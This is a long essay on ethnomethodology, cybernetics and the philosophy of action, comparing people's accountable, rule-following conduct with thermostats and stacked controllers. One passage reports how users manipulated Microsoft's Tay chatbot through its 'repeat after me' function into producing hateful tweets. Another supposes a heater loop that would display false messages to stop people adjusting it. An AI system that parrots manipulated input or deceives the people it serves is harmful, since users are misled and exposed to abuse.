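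To find out what happens then, Garfinkel had students play noughts and crosses with friends, relatives, acquaintances and strangers. *Social Beings and Social Actions* (Jarske, 2016) reports that the student let the other person go first, rubbed out that person's mark, put it in a different square and then made his own move, giving no sign that anything was unusual. Garfinkel states the rules as two players taking turns to mark an empty square on a three-by-three board. He doesn't mention that a mark has to stay where it was put.

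The students reported 253 games. Opponents were typically confused, then tried to make sense of the strange move. Some decided they were playing a new game in which rubbing out was legal. Others took the move as a joke or a prank, which ended the game, and others kept to the usual rules and accused the student of cheating. Those who tried to make the move normal without giving up the original game were the most disturbed. Children, especially those aged five to eleven, stayed bewildered longer than adults. Opponents of every age expressed distrust, including close friends as well as strangers.

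People who could see the move as part of some other activity coped better than those who could not, which supports Garfinkel's view that players use the rules to recognize what a move *is* before they use them to judge whether it is allowed. The measurements were crude because the students who spoiled the games also rated the reactions, immediately afterward. A comparison with openly rude opponents would have helped show how much of the upset came from the move's senselessness and how much from bad manners.

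A game is also sealed off from other events in a way that most of life isn't, as Watson points out, and Garfinkel soon moved to ordinary conversation. He asked students to talk with a friend or acquaintance and insist that the other person explain commonplace remarks. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five encounters, and Garfinkel printed a selection. A woman told a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tyre, and he asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then answered angrily that "a flat tire is a flat tire". When a man waved and asked "How are you?", a student asked whether he meant health, finances, school work or peace of mind. The man went red and said that he was only trying to be polite and didn't give a damn. For a minute and a half, another student's fiancée answered his questions as if they were reasonable. She then began asking why he was putting them to her,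 and finally hid her face behind a magazine.

In another exercise from the book, students spent between fifteen minutes and an hour in their own homes behaving as if they were lodgers. They were polite and formal, avoided anything personal, and spoke only when spoken to. A few families took it as a joke or thought the student wanted something. Most were astonished, and many became angry and called the student selfish, nasty or rude. One son asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether she would mind if he had a snack from the refrigerator. She replied that he had been helping himself to snacks for years and demanded to know what had got into him.

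His courteous question would have been correct at a stranger's house, but at home it was an insult because it treated his mother as a landlady. Like the demands for clarification, it shows that ordinary people enforce vagueness and familiarity as firmly as they enforce rules. When a student asks what "flat tyre" means, his friends fault him for seeking precision.

The victims also kept asking for explanations. "Are you sick?" and "What came over you?" both suggest a reason that would make the behaviour sensible again. The students had broken no written rule, but once their conduct stopped being recognisable, people demanded that they account for it aloud. The evidence is a set of anecdotes that students wrote up and Garfinkel selected, so it can't show how often people react like this or how far the pattern extends beyond the students' own families and friends. But it does reveal an expectation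 that people would have had trouble naming if asked.

### Excuses, justifications and refusals

Other sociologists have used "account" for something narrower. C. Wright Mills, in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), proposed treating motives as words that people offer when somebody questions their conduct, and that others accept as an answer. Which answers are acceptable varies by setting and period. Someone who leaves a well-paid job can say he wanted more time with his children, and in many offices that ends the questions, whether or not it was the reason.

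In *Accounts* (1968), Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman limited the term "account" to statements that explain unexpected or improper behaviour, and divided these into excuses and justifications. A man who has gone to the front of the bakery queue offers an excuse if he says, "Sorry, I didn't see that the line went round the corner." He admits that pushing in was wrong but denies full responsibility for it. If he says that his train leaves in four minutes, he is offering a justification, because he accepts that he pushed in but denies that it was wrong in the circumstances.

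Garfinkel's sense covers far more conduct. The five people who waited their turn had nothing to excuse, but their conduct was still accountable. So was the pushing in, since everyone in the shop could see what it was. Watson explains that Garfinkel was asking the prior question of how people identify an action as what it is. People must take a man to be jumping a queue before they can condemn him for it, or before an excuse or justification can repair what he did.

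Conversation analysts have found both senses of "accountable" together in ordinary exchanges. Suppose somebody asks, "Do you want to come round for supper on Friday?" A person who accepts can just say "I'd love to", but a person who declines will usually hesitate, say something appreciative, and give a reason, such as a sick child or an early start on Saturday. John Heritage, reviewing such research in *Garfinkel and Ethnomethodology* (1984), noted that people who refuse tend to say that they can't accept, not that they don't want to. This lets them decline without suggesting that they dislike the company.

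A bare "No" to the invitation would leave the host wondering what was wrong. Giving a reason for accepting can be just as odd. Somebody who replied, "Yes, because I have nothing in the fridge," would suggest that the supper alone wasn't reason enough. People therefore give a reason where others would notice its absence, and leave it out where it would raise a question nobody had asked. A system that explained every action equally would be like Garfinkel's students, who asked for explanations at every point.

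The child may not be ill, but hosts usually don't question such reasons, and the arrangement would work much less smoothly if they insisted on checking.

### The judgmental dope

Garfinkel thought that the social science of his day left out skills like these. He complained that it described people as one of two kinds of *judgmental dope*. The sociologists' "cultural dope" keeps society stable by choosing actions already accepted as legitimate in a common culture. The "psychological dope" does what his upbringing, conditioning and mental make-up compel him to do. In both descriptions, the judgments people make as a situation unfolds have no effect on what happens.

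Garfinkel supported the charge with one of his own exercises, which Watson also mentions. Students went into shops with fixed prices and tried to bargain. Many dreaded the assignment, which fits the explanation a sociologist might give, that shoppers pay the marked price because they have absorbed a rule against haggling. But students who had to try it several times often began to enjoy it, and some were surprised to get a better price. They had never tested the rule, so their past obedience was little evidence of how strongly it bound them. Garfinkel complained that a theorist who sees only the obedience assumes that the person couldn't have done otherwise.

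A thermostat fits the description in several ways. It has two alternatives, on and off, and an engineer fixed the conditions for each before it left the factory. It is about as close as a physical object comes to the precoded entries on the memory drum. Garfinkel imagined two chess players who agree on every move of a game in advance and treat the whole script as the rules, leaving open only whether they will keep to it. A thermostat's behavior over a year is similarly scripted, except that the weather it responds to isn't fixed in advance.

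The comparison with the thermostat fails because the dope is a description of a person that leaves out her judgment. When the friend looking after the flat turns off the heating because the window is out, the theory that she was following the instruction "keep it at 20" omits the part of her conduct that most needs explaining. Describing a thermostat as an executor of fixed alternatives omits nothing comparable, and an engineer who added judgment to the description would predict its switching no better. So a thermostat is what a person would be like if the theories Garfinkel attacked had been right. Whether some other machine does more than execute rules is a separate question.

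In Garfinkel's account, people are not dopes, but they don't always reflect on what they do either. He called the background of ordinary talk "seen but unnoticed". The people in the bakery don't deliberate about where to stand, and most would struggle to say how far behind the next person they normally stop. They show their competence in what they do, including how quickly they react when somebody gets it wrong.

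### Information without an agreed list

The objection to precoded alternatives goes back to Garfinkel's reading of the new science of communication. In 1948, the year of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the engineer Claude Shannon published a way of measuring information. It assumes a set of possible messages and counts how far the arrival of one narrows them down. If there are N equally likely messages, receiving one of them conveys

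log₂ N bits.

A signal that picks out one of eight dial settings carries three bits, because 2³ = 8. Shannon said that the meaning of a message was irrelevant to the engineering problem.

Garfinkel took up the theories of information then in circulation, including those from cybernetics, in a manuscript he wrote at Princeton in 1952, which was published in 2008 as *Toward a Sociological Theory of Information*. Rawls traces his whole approach to work back to the theory of communication, organisation and information he developed in those years. She writes that he thought social science had neglected the problem of how people come to see the same intelligible things. Watson reports that Garfinkel concluded there can be no information without trust. For example, a player can learn the state of a game from an opponent's mark on paper only if both players treat the mark as a move.

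Rawls gives an example from research by Christian Heath and Paul Luff on British doctors who refused to use an expensive new computerised record system. The doctors' old handwritten records had two or three lines for each visit, giving the patient's complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment, in that order. If the complaint was in quotation marks, a colleague could tell that the doctor hadn't taken it seriously. If there was no diagnosis, only a trivial treatment and a note of referral to the social worker, the colleague could infer that the doctor thought the patient mentally unstable. The computerised records were more complete, and by an engineer's count may well have contained more information, but doctors learned less from them because the system removed the arrangements on the page that they had used to draw these inferences.

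This is an objection to treating Shannon's measure as an account of what people do when they understand each other. It doesn't refute Shannon, who had set meaning aside. Somebody has to decide which differences count as different messages before information can be measured. The thermostat's designers decided this when they made temperature the only thing that could count as an error. The doctors worked it out among themselves over years of reading each other's notes, and they could add a new distinction by using it in a way their colleagues would understand.

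### Whose conduct was he describing?

Garfinkel wrote about *members*, people who have already mastered the methods of some group, beginning with its ordinary language. He took it for granted that members could make a queue or a family supper recognisable, and he wanted to know how they did it. He offered no test of membership and had no obvious need of one, because everybody in his studies of households, games and conversations was a person. Anyone who uses "accountable" as a standard for machines therefore goes beyond his work and has to defend doing so.

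Suppose a delivery robot rolls into the bakery, stops a step behind the last customer, and moves up when he does. The next person to arrive stands behind it. If accountable conduct is whatever members can recognise and report, the robot's conduct qualifies, but so does much that nobody would give a machine credit for. In one of Garfinkel's experiments, people seeking advice found good sense in yes-or-no answers given at random. Under a stricter standard, the robot would have to stop where it does because others will take it to be queuing, and so would move if they misread it. Under the trust conditions, which are stricter again, it would also have to expect the other customers to wait their turn, and expect that they expect the same of it. Garfinkel does not say in his studies which of these standards a machine should have to meet, and the robot could meet the first while failing the other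 two.

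## Would monitoring one's own monitoring be enough?

Garfinkel's trust conditions require people to have expectations about other people's expectations. This sounds like putting one level of control on top of another, so perhaps the delivery robot would become more like the customers if engineers gave it more levels. The philosopher Rom Harré described people in roughly these terms in a 1971 lecture at Oxford.

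Harré complained that psychologists treated a person as a complicated mechanism linking stimuli to responses, and treated her awareness of her own behaviour as little more than a spectator's. He thought the most important human power was monitoring how one controls one's performance. A model of such a creature would need more complex feedback than a thermostat's. He compared this feedback with that of an aircraft's automatic pilot, which contains a model of itself and its surroundings and matches its performance against that model. He suggested that a person also contains a model of this model, and uses it to control features such as the style of her actions.

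Suppose the woman in the cold room goes to shut the window again. Her hand finds the catch by negative feedback. She knows that the frame sticks and that a hard push will make it bang, so she has a model of herself and the window. If she then notices that the way she is about to shut it will look like a reproach, and shuts it gently instead, she is adjusting her style.

Harré and the psychologist Paul Secord developed the idea in *The Explanation of Social Behaviour* (1972). They described a person as somebody who acts and also watches, comments on and criticises his own performance, and they treated the comments as evidence. Christensen (2019), in *The Second Cognitive Revolution*, a collection of essays on Harré, writes that Harré and Secord asked researchers to take people's accounts of their actions seriously, though not uncritically. Harré (1978) added in *The Augmentation of Psychology*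 that the standard experiment, which varies one condition and measures the response, prevents psychologists from studying self-control even if they believe in it.

An order of monitoring, like an order of prediction, is a count. If people differ from the automatic pilot only by having one more level of monitoring, the difference is one of degree, and adding a level to the automatic pilot would remove it. An engineer can test this by adding levels to a thermostat.

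### Three controllers for one heater

Suppose a fan heater warms a small, draughty room by 0.4 °C a minute, and the room cools by 0.2 °C a minute when the heater is off. The thermostat switches at 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, as before, so the gap is 1 °C. Ignoring stored heat, the time from one start to the next is

gap ÷ warming rate + gap ÷ cooling rate = 1 ÷ 0.4 + 1 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 minutes,

or eight starts an hour. The manufacturer recommends six, because frequent switching wears out the contacts. An engineer therefore adds a second controller that checks the rate every hour. It widens the gap by 0.5 °C if there are more than six starts an hour, and narrows it by the same amount if there are fewer. This overshoots, so she adds a third controller to adjust the second.

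| Controller | What it measures | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Room temperature | Heater on or off | 8 starts an hour |
| Second | Starts per hour | Width of the gap, in steps of 0.5 °C | The gap alternates between 1 °C and 1.5 °C |
| Third | Reversals by the second controller | Size of the steps, which it halves at each reversal | The gap goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375 °C, and closes in on 1.33 °C, which gives 6 starts an hour |

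Each controller corrects a fault that the one below it can't detect. The first doesn't measure how often it switches, and the second doesn't measure how often it reverses. The third is a clear case of higher-order monitoring, because it monitors the second controller's monitoring.

Harré could object that the third controller has no model of anything. The engineer can give it a small model of the room, the heater and the thermostat by supplying the two rates and the formula. Six starts an hour means a cycle of ten minutes, and each degree of gap adds 7.5 minutes to the cycle, so the controller can calculate a gap of 10 ÷ 7.5 = 1.33 °C and set it at once.

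The controllers' behavior isn't addressed to anyone. The householder may notice that the room gets slightly colder before the heater starts and wonder whether something is broken. But the controllers would do the same in an empty house, and they will keep doing it if she misunderstands. The extra levels give an engineer more conduct to describe, but none of it is displayed conduct, and adding a fourth controller to adjust the third wouldn't change that.

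On Harré's account, the woman who shuts the window gently is also using a high level of control. Unlike the heater's third controller, she monitors how her action will look to the other people in the room.

### Responding to oneself as others do

George Herbert Mead, an American philosopher who influenced Harré, had made other people's responses central to meaning. In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), he described two dogs about to fight. One dog's readiness to attack makes the other shift position, which makes the first shift in turn. Each dog responds to the other's gestures, but Mead denied that either means anything by them. He thought a gesture becomes meaningful when it arouses in the person making it, at least in a preliminary form, the response it arouses in others. If you ask somebody to fetch a chair for a visitor, you also arouse in yourself a tendency to fetch it, and you may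 get it yourself if they are slow. Mead thought the voice especially suited to this because speakers hear their own words much as others do.

Monitoring one's own monitoring would not be enough, because Grey Walter's tortoise would meet that condition. Its lamp stopped other tortoises' steering and, when reflected in a mirror, its own. But the tortoise couldn't use its response to the lamp to shape the signal for somebody else, as a speaker can. She may start to say "You've left the window open again", anticipate how it will sound, and change it to "Is anyone else cold?"

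Suppose the engineer gives the heater a small screen and one more loop. The loop counts how often somebody turns the dial soon after the gap changes, and tries different messages until people do this less often. This loop doesn't monitor any other controller, so it is at no higher level than the first, but it is the only one whose behaviour depends on how people interpret what the heater does. It would still accept false messages, because a false "Heating already at maximum" might stop people from touching the dial just as well as a true message would.

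The sociologist Anthony Giddens also thought that having levels was less important than what people do with them. In *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979), he used the cycle of poverty to distinguish three ways a pattern of social life can keep going. In a causal loop, deprivation leads to poor schooling, which leads to badly paid work, which leads to deprivation again, without anything controlling the sequence. A school examination that filters which children get ahead adds regulation by feedback. When a ministry studies the cycle and intervenes to change it, Giddens calls the process "reflexive self-regulation". Unlike Garfinkel, he uses "reflexive" for people's ability to monitor what they do.

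Giddens (1984), in *The constitution of society*, lists only causal loops and deliberate regulation. The middle category is useful here because a thermostat has a target, unlike the cycle of poverty. The ministry resembles the heater's second controller, since both adjust a process that was already running. But Giddens adds that theories about social life tend to become part of it. Parents may read about the ministry's change to the examination and start paying for different coaching, whereas the room doesn't respond to the reasons for widening the gap.

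In *New Rules of Sociological Method*, Giddens (1993) connects people's self-monitoring with what they expect of one another. Somebody who is asked why she did something trivial can answer "for no reason" and still seem competent, but others expect her to have a reason for anything important. Giddens argues that the ability to self-monitor depends on mastering language, including the words "I", "me" and "you", which children master between about two and three. "You" is hard to learn by copying, because a child who hears it applied to herself has to call herself "I".

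He probably put the start of self-monitoring too late. In *Infants Ask for Help When They Know They Don't Know* (2016), Louise Goupil and colleagues hid a toy and asked 20-month-olds to point to where it was. Some of the children had learned they could turn to a parent for help instead. They tended to do so when they were likely to be wrong, which suggests they could monitor their own uncertainty before they could say much about it. This is evidence that not all self-monitoring requires language, but giving reasons may still require it.

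Harré later gave other people a larger part in his account. The psychologist Jack Martin, writing in Christensen's collection, traces the change through Harré's *Personal Being* (1984). According to that book, children learn to command themselves by hearing others urge them on, and to push themselves into action by seeing people push each other. On this view, being an agent involves holding a theory, learned from others, that one has the power to decide and act. Harré (2012) was still asking how far social life creates or modifies consciousness, mainly through language.

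Martin thinks that "theory" makes this sound too intellectual. Drawing on Mead, he points to games such as hide-and-seek, in which a child takes turns hiding and looking. When she hides, she can remember what it was like to look, and she eventually learns to keep both positions in mind at once. On this account, children develop their inner monitor through their dealings with other people. Adding controllers to a heater gives it the same levels of monitoring, but no dealings with others. A machine might acquire the same ability in a different way from children, but its designer would have to provide for other people's points of view, and another level of control doesn't do that by itself.

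### The authority of a higher level

A similar proposal about desires met a more general objection. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, also published in 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants to resist it. If the addict wants to act on the desire to resist, he has a desire about his own desires. Another addict may not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called such a creature a *wanton* and held that a wanton is not a person, even if it is very good at getting what it wants.

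The philosopher Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still a desire. Adding it to a conflict adds another contender, but doesn't explain why this one should count as what the agent really wants. The addict might even be a wanton about his higher-order desires. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires. Watson thought this arbitrary, because it forbids any further step upwards without explaining why the series should stop there. He also pointed out that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on.

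Gary Watson's objection, which he made about free action, also applies to monitoring. If a loose wire makes the heater's counter record three starts for every real one, the second controller widens the gap until the count falls to six an hour, which means only two real starts, or a cycle of 30 minutes. The gap is then 30 ÷ 7.5 = 4 °C, and the room swings between 18 °C and 22 °C, which is worse than the first controller did on its own.

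The X-15, an American rocket plane, had an adaptive control system that was supposed to lower its own gain when it detected too much oscillation. During a dive in 1967, the system failed to lower the gain enough as the air grew denser. The oscillation continued and the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared it with checking a sum. Someone who has done a calculation twice could check it again, but stopping is not arbitrary if she is confident that further checks would agree. This is a good reply to the worry about an endless series, and the heater's third controller can settle in a similar way. It helps less with the question of authority. Repeating a calculation is useful because the sum has a right answer and careful checking tends to find it. Three checks by a faulty method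 would give no more reason for confidence than one. Whether commitment to a reason can supply such a standard is a separate question from how many levels a person has.

The philosopher Richard Moran makes a related point about belief in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A patient may accept, on her therapist's evidence, that she believes her brother betrayed her. She then has a belief about her belief, but that isn't enough to make the first belief conscious in the ordinary way, because she knows about it as she might know about someone else's. Moran argues that people have a role in making up their minds as well as in observing them. The heater's upper controllers also do more than observe, since they change the controllers below. But the manufacturer set the limit of six starts an hour, and no controller in the stack can consider whether that limit is a good one.

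### Beyond the thermostat

These objections count against the idea that enough levels of monitoring would make something a person, but they don't show that an artefact couldn't be a person. Harré's model doesn't rule that out either. In the 1971 lecture he said that the mathematics of the new psychology would be systems theory, which engineers also use. He was a materialist, and held that mental and bodily states differ roughly as a statement differs from the sounds that express it. He argued that if people monitor themselves, their nervous systems must contain mechanisms for doing so, but he gave no reason why such mechanisms could work only in nerves.

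The thermostat was also an easy example to criticize, because cyberneticians had built more complex devices long before 1971. In 1948 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a set of four linked electrical units. Each unit had a needle that ordinary feedback tended to keep near the centre. If a needle stayed too far out, a switch kept changing that unit's settings at random until the whole set became stable. The homeostat therefore already had one loop that changed how another worked.

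*Second-order cybernetics*, a term that the physicist Heinz von Foerster introduced in the 1970s, concerns observers who study their own observing. *Cybernetics's Reflexive Turns* (2008) describes it as one of several attempts by cyberneticians to include themselves in the circular processes they studied. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had already suggested that the American Society for Cybernetics apply its ideas to itself. Glanville's view that an observer gives the parts of a loop the roles of controller and controlled belongs to the same tradition. Whether an engineer studying a heater is practising second-order cybernetics doesn't depend on how many controllers the heater has. Second-order cybernetics is therefore a good reply to the objection that cybernetics had no place for the person describing the system, but it doesn't make the heater any more capable of describing itself.

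The British cybernetician Gordon Pask came closer to building a machine that takes part in an exchange. In the 1950s he built Musicolour, which used a musician's playing to control coloured lights. If the playing became repetitive, the machine grew less responsive, and the musician had to try something new to get the lights back. Pask called this boredom. One loop adjusted the sensitivity of another, as in the stacked heater. But the musician could respond to the adjustment and so change what the machine did next, which is more of an exchange than the heater's controllers have with the householder. Musicolour worked the same way, though, whether or not he understood why the lights had faded.

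Pask's later theory of conversation made understanding part of the exchange. In his *teachback* method, a learner explains a topic to the teacher, including how and why something works, and the teacher questions her until they agree. A learner who explains a float valve wrongly has to try again, however carefully she has monitored her own thinking. Pask distinguished the participants in such a conversation from the brains or machines that carried out their thinking, so a participant didn't have to be a separate human being and could be artificial.

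## Does being bound by reasons and rules make a difference in kind?

When Pask's learner gives a wrong explanation, it falls short of a standard that she accepts as applying to what she said, which is more than being unusual or unwelcome to her teacher. Philosophers call such standards norms. The strongest philosophical case for a difference in kind between people and regulators starts from norms and from the reasons people give when others hold them to one.

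### A particular sense of "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Suppose a woman says she shut the window because it was freezing. She has given a reason, and someone can tell her it was a poor one. That criticism would not apply if she said she jumped because a door slammed, since the slam was only the cause of her jump.

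The question "Why?" doesn't always apply. A man asked why he is sawing Smith's plank may reject the question by replying that he didn't know it was Smith's. He was intentionally sawing a plank, but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, although the same movements did both. Anscombe concluded that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others, depending on what the agent knows he is doing. He must also know it without having to watch himself, much as Taylor had said of purposes. Replying "no particular reason", however, does answer the question. Anscombe compared it to saying "none" when asked how much money you have in your pocket.

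In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A thermostat can have both kinds of mismatch. When the room doesn't match the setting, the thermostat changes the room, and when the reading doesn't match the room, the reading is wrong. The contrast between the list and the record therefore doesn't separate people from feedback devices.

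Anscombe didn't require the agent to be able to answer her question either. She thought a cat stalking a bird has an intention, though it can't express one, because we describe the cat as doing one thing in order to do another, such as crouching to get closer. But we describe torpedoes that way too. A defender of the difference has to say what makes a reason the agent's own. The householder who set the dial to 20 had a reason for wanting the heating on, but it isn't obvious what would give the thermostat one as well. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, has one of the most developed answers.

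### Governors, parrots and speakers

Brandom accepts much of what the cyberneticians claimed. Watt's governor and a hunting cat both act, register the result and act again, and he thinks this gives them a practical directedness towards things, which people share. Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, mentions such "Test-Operate-Test-Exit feedback loops" as one way simple abilities combine into complex ones. He looks for the difference between people and feedback machines in something other than feedback.

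The ability to tell things apart does not make people different in kind from machines. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, points out that a lump of iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts them into two kinds. Thermostats and land mines do the same. A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" on exactly the occasions when a person would say it. The parrot and the person would then share a reliable disposition to respond to red things.

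The parrot, however, doesn't treat red as ruling out green, as following from scarlet, or as implying that the thing has a colour. People can learn from its squawk, as they do from a fuel gauge, but they draw the conclusion themselves. A speaker who says "That's red" makes a move in what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. She endorses a claim that, like a claim about the cold room, can support other claims and need support itself.

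| "It's below 19.5 °C in here" | Examples |
|---|---|
| What follows from it | It's below 20 °C. A heater set to start at 19.5 °C should be running. |
| What it excludes | The room is at 22 °C. |
| What would support it | A good thermometer in the middle of the room reads 19 °C. |
| What would undermine that support | Somebody has been holding an ice pack against the thermometer. |

A person can understand a claim without knowing everything it commits her to, since the list is endless. Brandom calls this kind of understanding "a more-or-less affair", but adds that someone with no idea what a claim would commit her to attaches no meaning to it.

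He concludes from this that no language could consist only of reports, because something counts as a report only if speakers can also reason from it and to it. A parrot with a thousand phrases, each reliably set off by the right object, would be no closer to making a claim than a parrot with one. If he is right, the parrot and the speaker differ in kind.

Someone who can make claims can also withhold them, as Sellars's story of a tie shop shows. John, who sells ties, can name their colours reliably by daylight. When the shop installs electric lights, he finds that some blue ties now make him want to say "green". He learns to say "It looks green" instead. According to Brandom, John is expressing the same inclination to call the tie green without endorsing that claim, rather than reporting a different object, an appearance. Likewise, a person who knows that there is a candle under the thermostat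 can say that the room seems warm according to the dial, whereas the thermostat opens its contacts because it cannot register warmth without acting on it.

Brandom, following Kant, holds that the difference between a speaker and a parrot is normative, not one of substance. An actor who says "I do" in a stage wedding makes the same sounds as a bridegroom, with the same muscles, but he hasn't married anyone, and no chemical difference between the two men explains why. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) similarly describes making a claim as "exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible". This account gives a reason to deny that the parrot is claiming anything, but since it doesn't require protein or nerves, it gives no reason to deny that a machine ever could.

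Brandom extends the idea from claims to conduct. His essay *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* connects an action with reasoning that leads to it and shows the agent's reasons. A belief corresponds to a commitment about how things are, and an intention corresponds to a commitment to act. The man with the shopping list has committed himself to buying butter, so the margarine in his basket is his mistake.

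*Games and Workshops* (2010) argues that comparing language to a game makes Brandom's view incoherent, and that the norms of language are more like those for using the tools in a workshop. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule that helps to define chess, whereas a carpenter who hits a nail with a spanner only does the job badly. If speech is more like carpentry, its standards depend on what people are trying to get done. Animals try to get things done too, so the line between people and animals would be less sharp than Brandom makes it. But claims can be inconsistent with each other in a way that tools can't, and the workshop model has to account for that.

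### A thermostat with a voice

Suppose a manufacturer fits a thermostat with a loudspeaker. Each time the contacts close, the loudspeaker plays a recording that says "I switched on because it was below 19.5." The recording correctly explains why the thermostat switched on, and it has the form of an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?"

One January evening the heating starts, the recording plays, and a visitor says, "But the window is open." He means that a temperature below 19.5 degrees was a poor reason for heating the room, because the heat will go straight outside. He isn't disputing the temperature itself.

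If the householder had turned the heating on herself and given the same explanation, she could reply to the visitor in several ways. She could say that she hadn't noticed the open window, but then she gives up her reason and ought to turn the heating off or shut the window. She could say that the pipes might freeze, which adds a second reason, and the visitor may ask whether they are insulated. Or she could say that the window will be open for only five minutes, and he can hold her to that if it stays open longer. Each reply changes what she has committed herself to, and so what he may ask next.

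The thermostat's recording plays again the next time the heating starts. Cold air reaching the sensor may make that happen sooner than usual, so the device sends heat into the street more often and plays the same reason each time. A householder who behaved like this would be stubborn or rude, but the thermostat is neither, because nothing it does would count as ignoring the person who objects. If he turns the dial down to 15, the heating stops, but he has changed the target without persuading anyone.

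The manufacturer could add a window sensor and a second recording, "I switched off because the window is open." If a neighbour objected that the pipes were about to freeze, the manufacturer could add a frost sensor and a third recording. But somebody might then point out that a plumber had drained the pipes in December. Recordings can answer only objections that somebody foresaw, though this leaves open whether another sort of machine could do more.

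In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn conversation from people on Twitter. Brooker, Dutton and Mair's *The new ghosts in the machine* describes how malicious users discovered that Tay reproduced the phrases they sent and had a "repeat after me" function. Within 16 hours it had produced nearly 100,000 tweets, an increasing number of them hateful, and Microsoft had to shut it down and explain the tweets itself. As the paper points out, the users who fed Tay praise of Hitler were experimenting to see which inputs came back as outputs, rather than trying to persuade it.

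### Conforming to a rule and following one

The visitor and the householder assume that there are right and wrong ways of going on from what somebody has said. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what makes a way of going on right. He imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. His earlier answers don't prove him wrong, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that".

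Saul Kripke gave the problem a sharper form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defined an operation called "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x ⊕ y = 5.

Every sum you have done fits both addition and a different function, quus. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If you now answer 125 to 68 + 57, what about your past use of the plus sign makes that answer correct?

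To *follow* a rule is to treat it as the standard for what one does. *Conforming* to a rule only means behaving in a way that fits it, and any finite stretch of behaviour fits indefinitely many rules. If a thermostat's contacts stick in damp weather, so that it switches on at 18.9 °C instead of 19.5 °C, it breaks the rule "switch on at 19.5" but conforms to the rule "19.5 when dry, 18.9 when damp". An engineer who looked only at the metal would have no reason to prefer the first rule, but the designer's drawings provide one. Wittgenstein remarked that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts may bend, break or melt.

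Kripke's problem is about people, who are also finite and make mistakes when they are tired, so it doesn't establish that people follow rules and machines can't. Wittgenstein denied that a private interpretation could settle what a rule requires, since thinking one is following a rule isn't the same as following it. He looked instead to training, custom and correction. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom similarly traces norms to the way people treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect.

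Critics reply with a dilemma. If he describes this treatment as mere behaviour, it will fit countless different norms, just as the same sums fit both plus and quus. If he describes it as *correct* treatment, he has assumed what he set out to explain. A defender can accept the circle but deny that it is vicious, arguing that each person's corrections are open to correction by others and tend to converge over time. This would be a kind of feedback loop, but it would run between people and have no target set in advance.

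Button, Coulter and colleagues (1995), in *Computers, Minds and Conduct*, used ideas from Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle to argue against the claim that minds work like computers. Two of the four, Graham Button and Wes Sharrock, had been applying similar arguments to conversation. People who meet usually return a greeting. If someone doesn't, the rule still stands, because the others use it to infer that he is offended, is deaf or hasn't seen them. He can break the rule, apologise by citing it, or deny that it applies to a stranger. A program with the instruction "if greeted, greet" either executes it or has a fault, so on this argument it only conforms to the rule, whereas a person follows it.

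This argument is persuasive against programs that treat a social rule as an instruction, but it leaves open whether someone could write a program that treats a rule as a standard and uses a missing reply as evidence of something. Coulter (2008), in *25 theses against cognitivism*, says that people follow rules and their brains do not, though brains make it possible. If he is right, we can't infer that a robot doesn't follow rules from the fact that its circuits don't, any more than we can infer this about a person from the same fact about neurons.

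Brooker and colleagues apply the 1995 argument to AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They don't dispute the engineering, but they object to its makers' claim that it had "mastered" the game, because the makers also accept that it doesn't know it is playing. One can put the objection in terms of rules. AlphaGo chose only among legal moves, so it never had to resist cheating. A human player knows that she could nudge a stone while her opponent looks away, and that it would be wrong.

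Arguments from the ordinary meaning of "master" or "follow" are weaker when usage is changing, and Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that people would come to speak of machines as thinking. But the objection to AlphaGo would stand even if usage changed, because the program could not recognise a breach of a rule, accept a correction or cite the rule. *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) credits Wittgenstein as the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. This condition is demanding, but a machine might have a history.

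### Can a faulty device be wrong?

The damp thermostat also suggests a reply to Brandom. If it ought to have switched on at 19.5, some norm applies to it, so being subject to norms can't be what sets people apart. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske built theories of meaning on this idea. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom lists both among philosophers who care more than he does about what concept users share with other creatures.

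Millikan derived norms from history in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and have offspring with hearts by pumping blood. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we call it diseased. A function can also be something that rarely happens. Sperm have the function of reaching an egg, though very few do. Millikan's standard therefore passes the basic test for a norm, which is that what is correct can differ from what is common.

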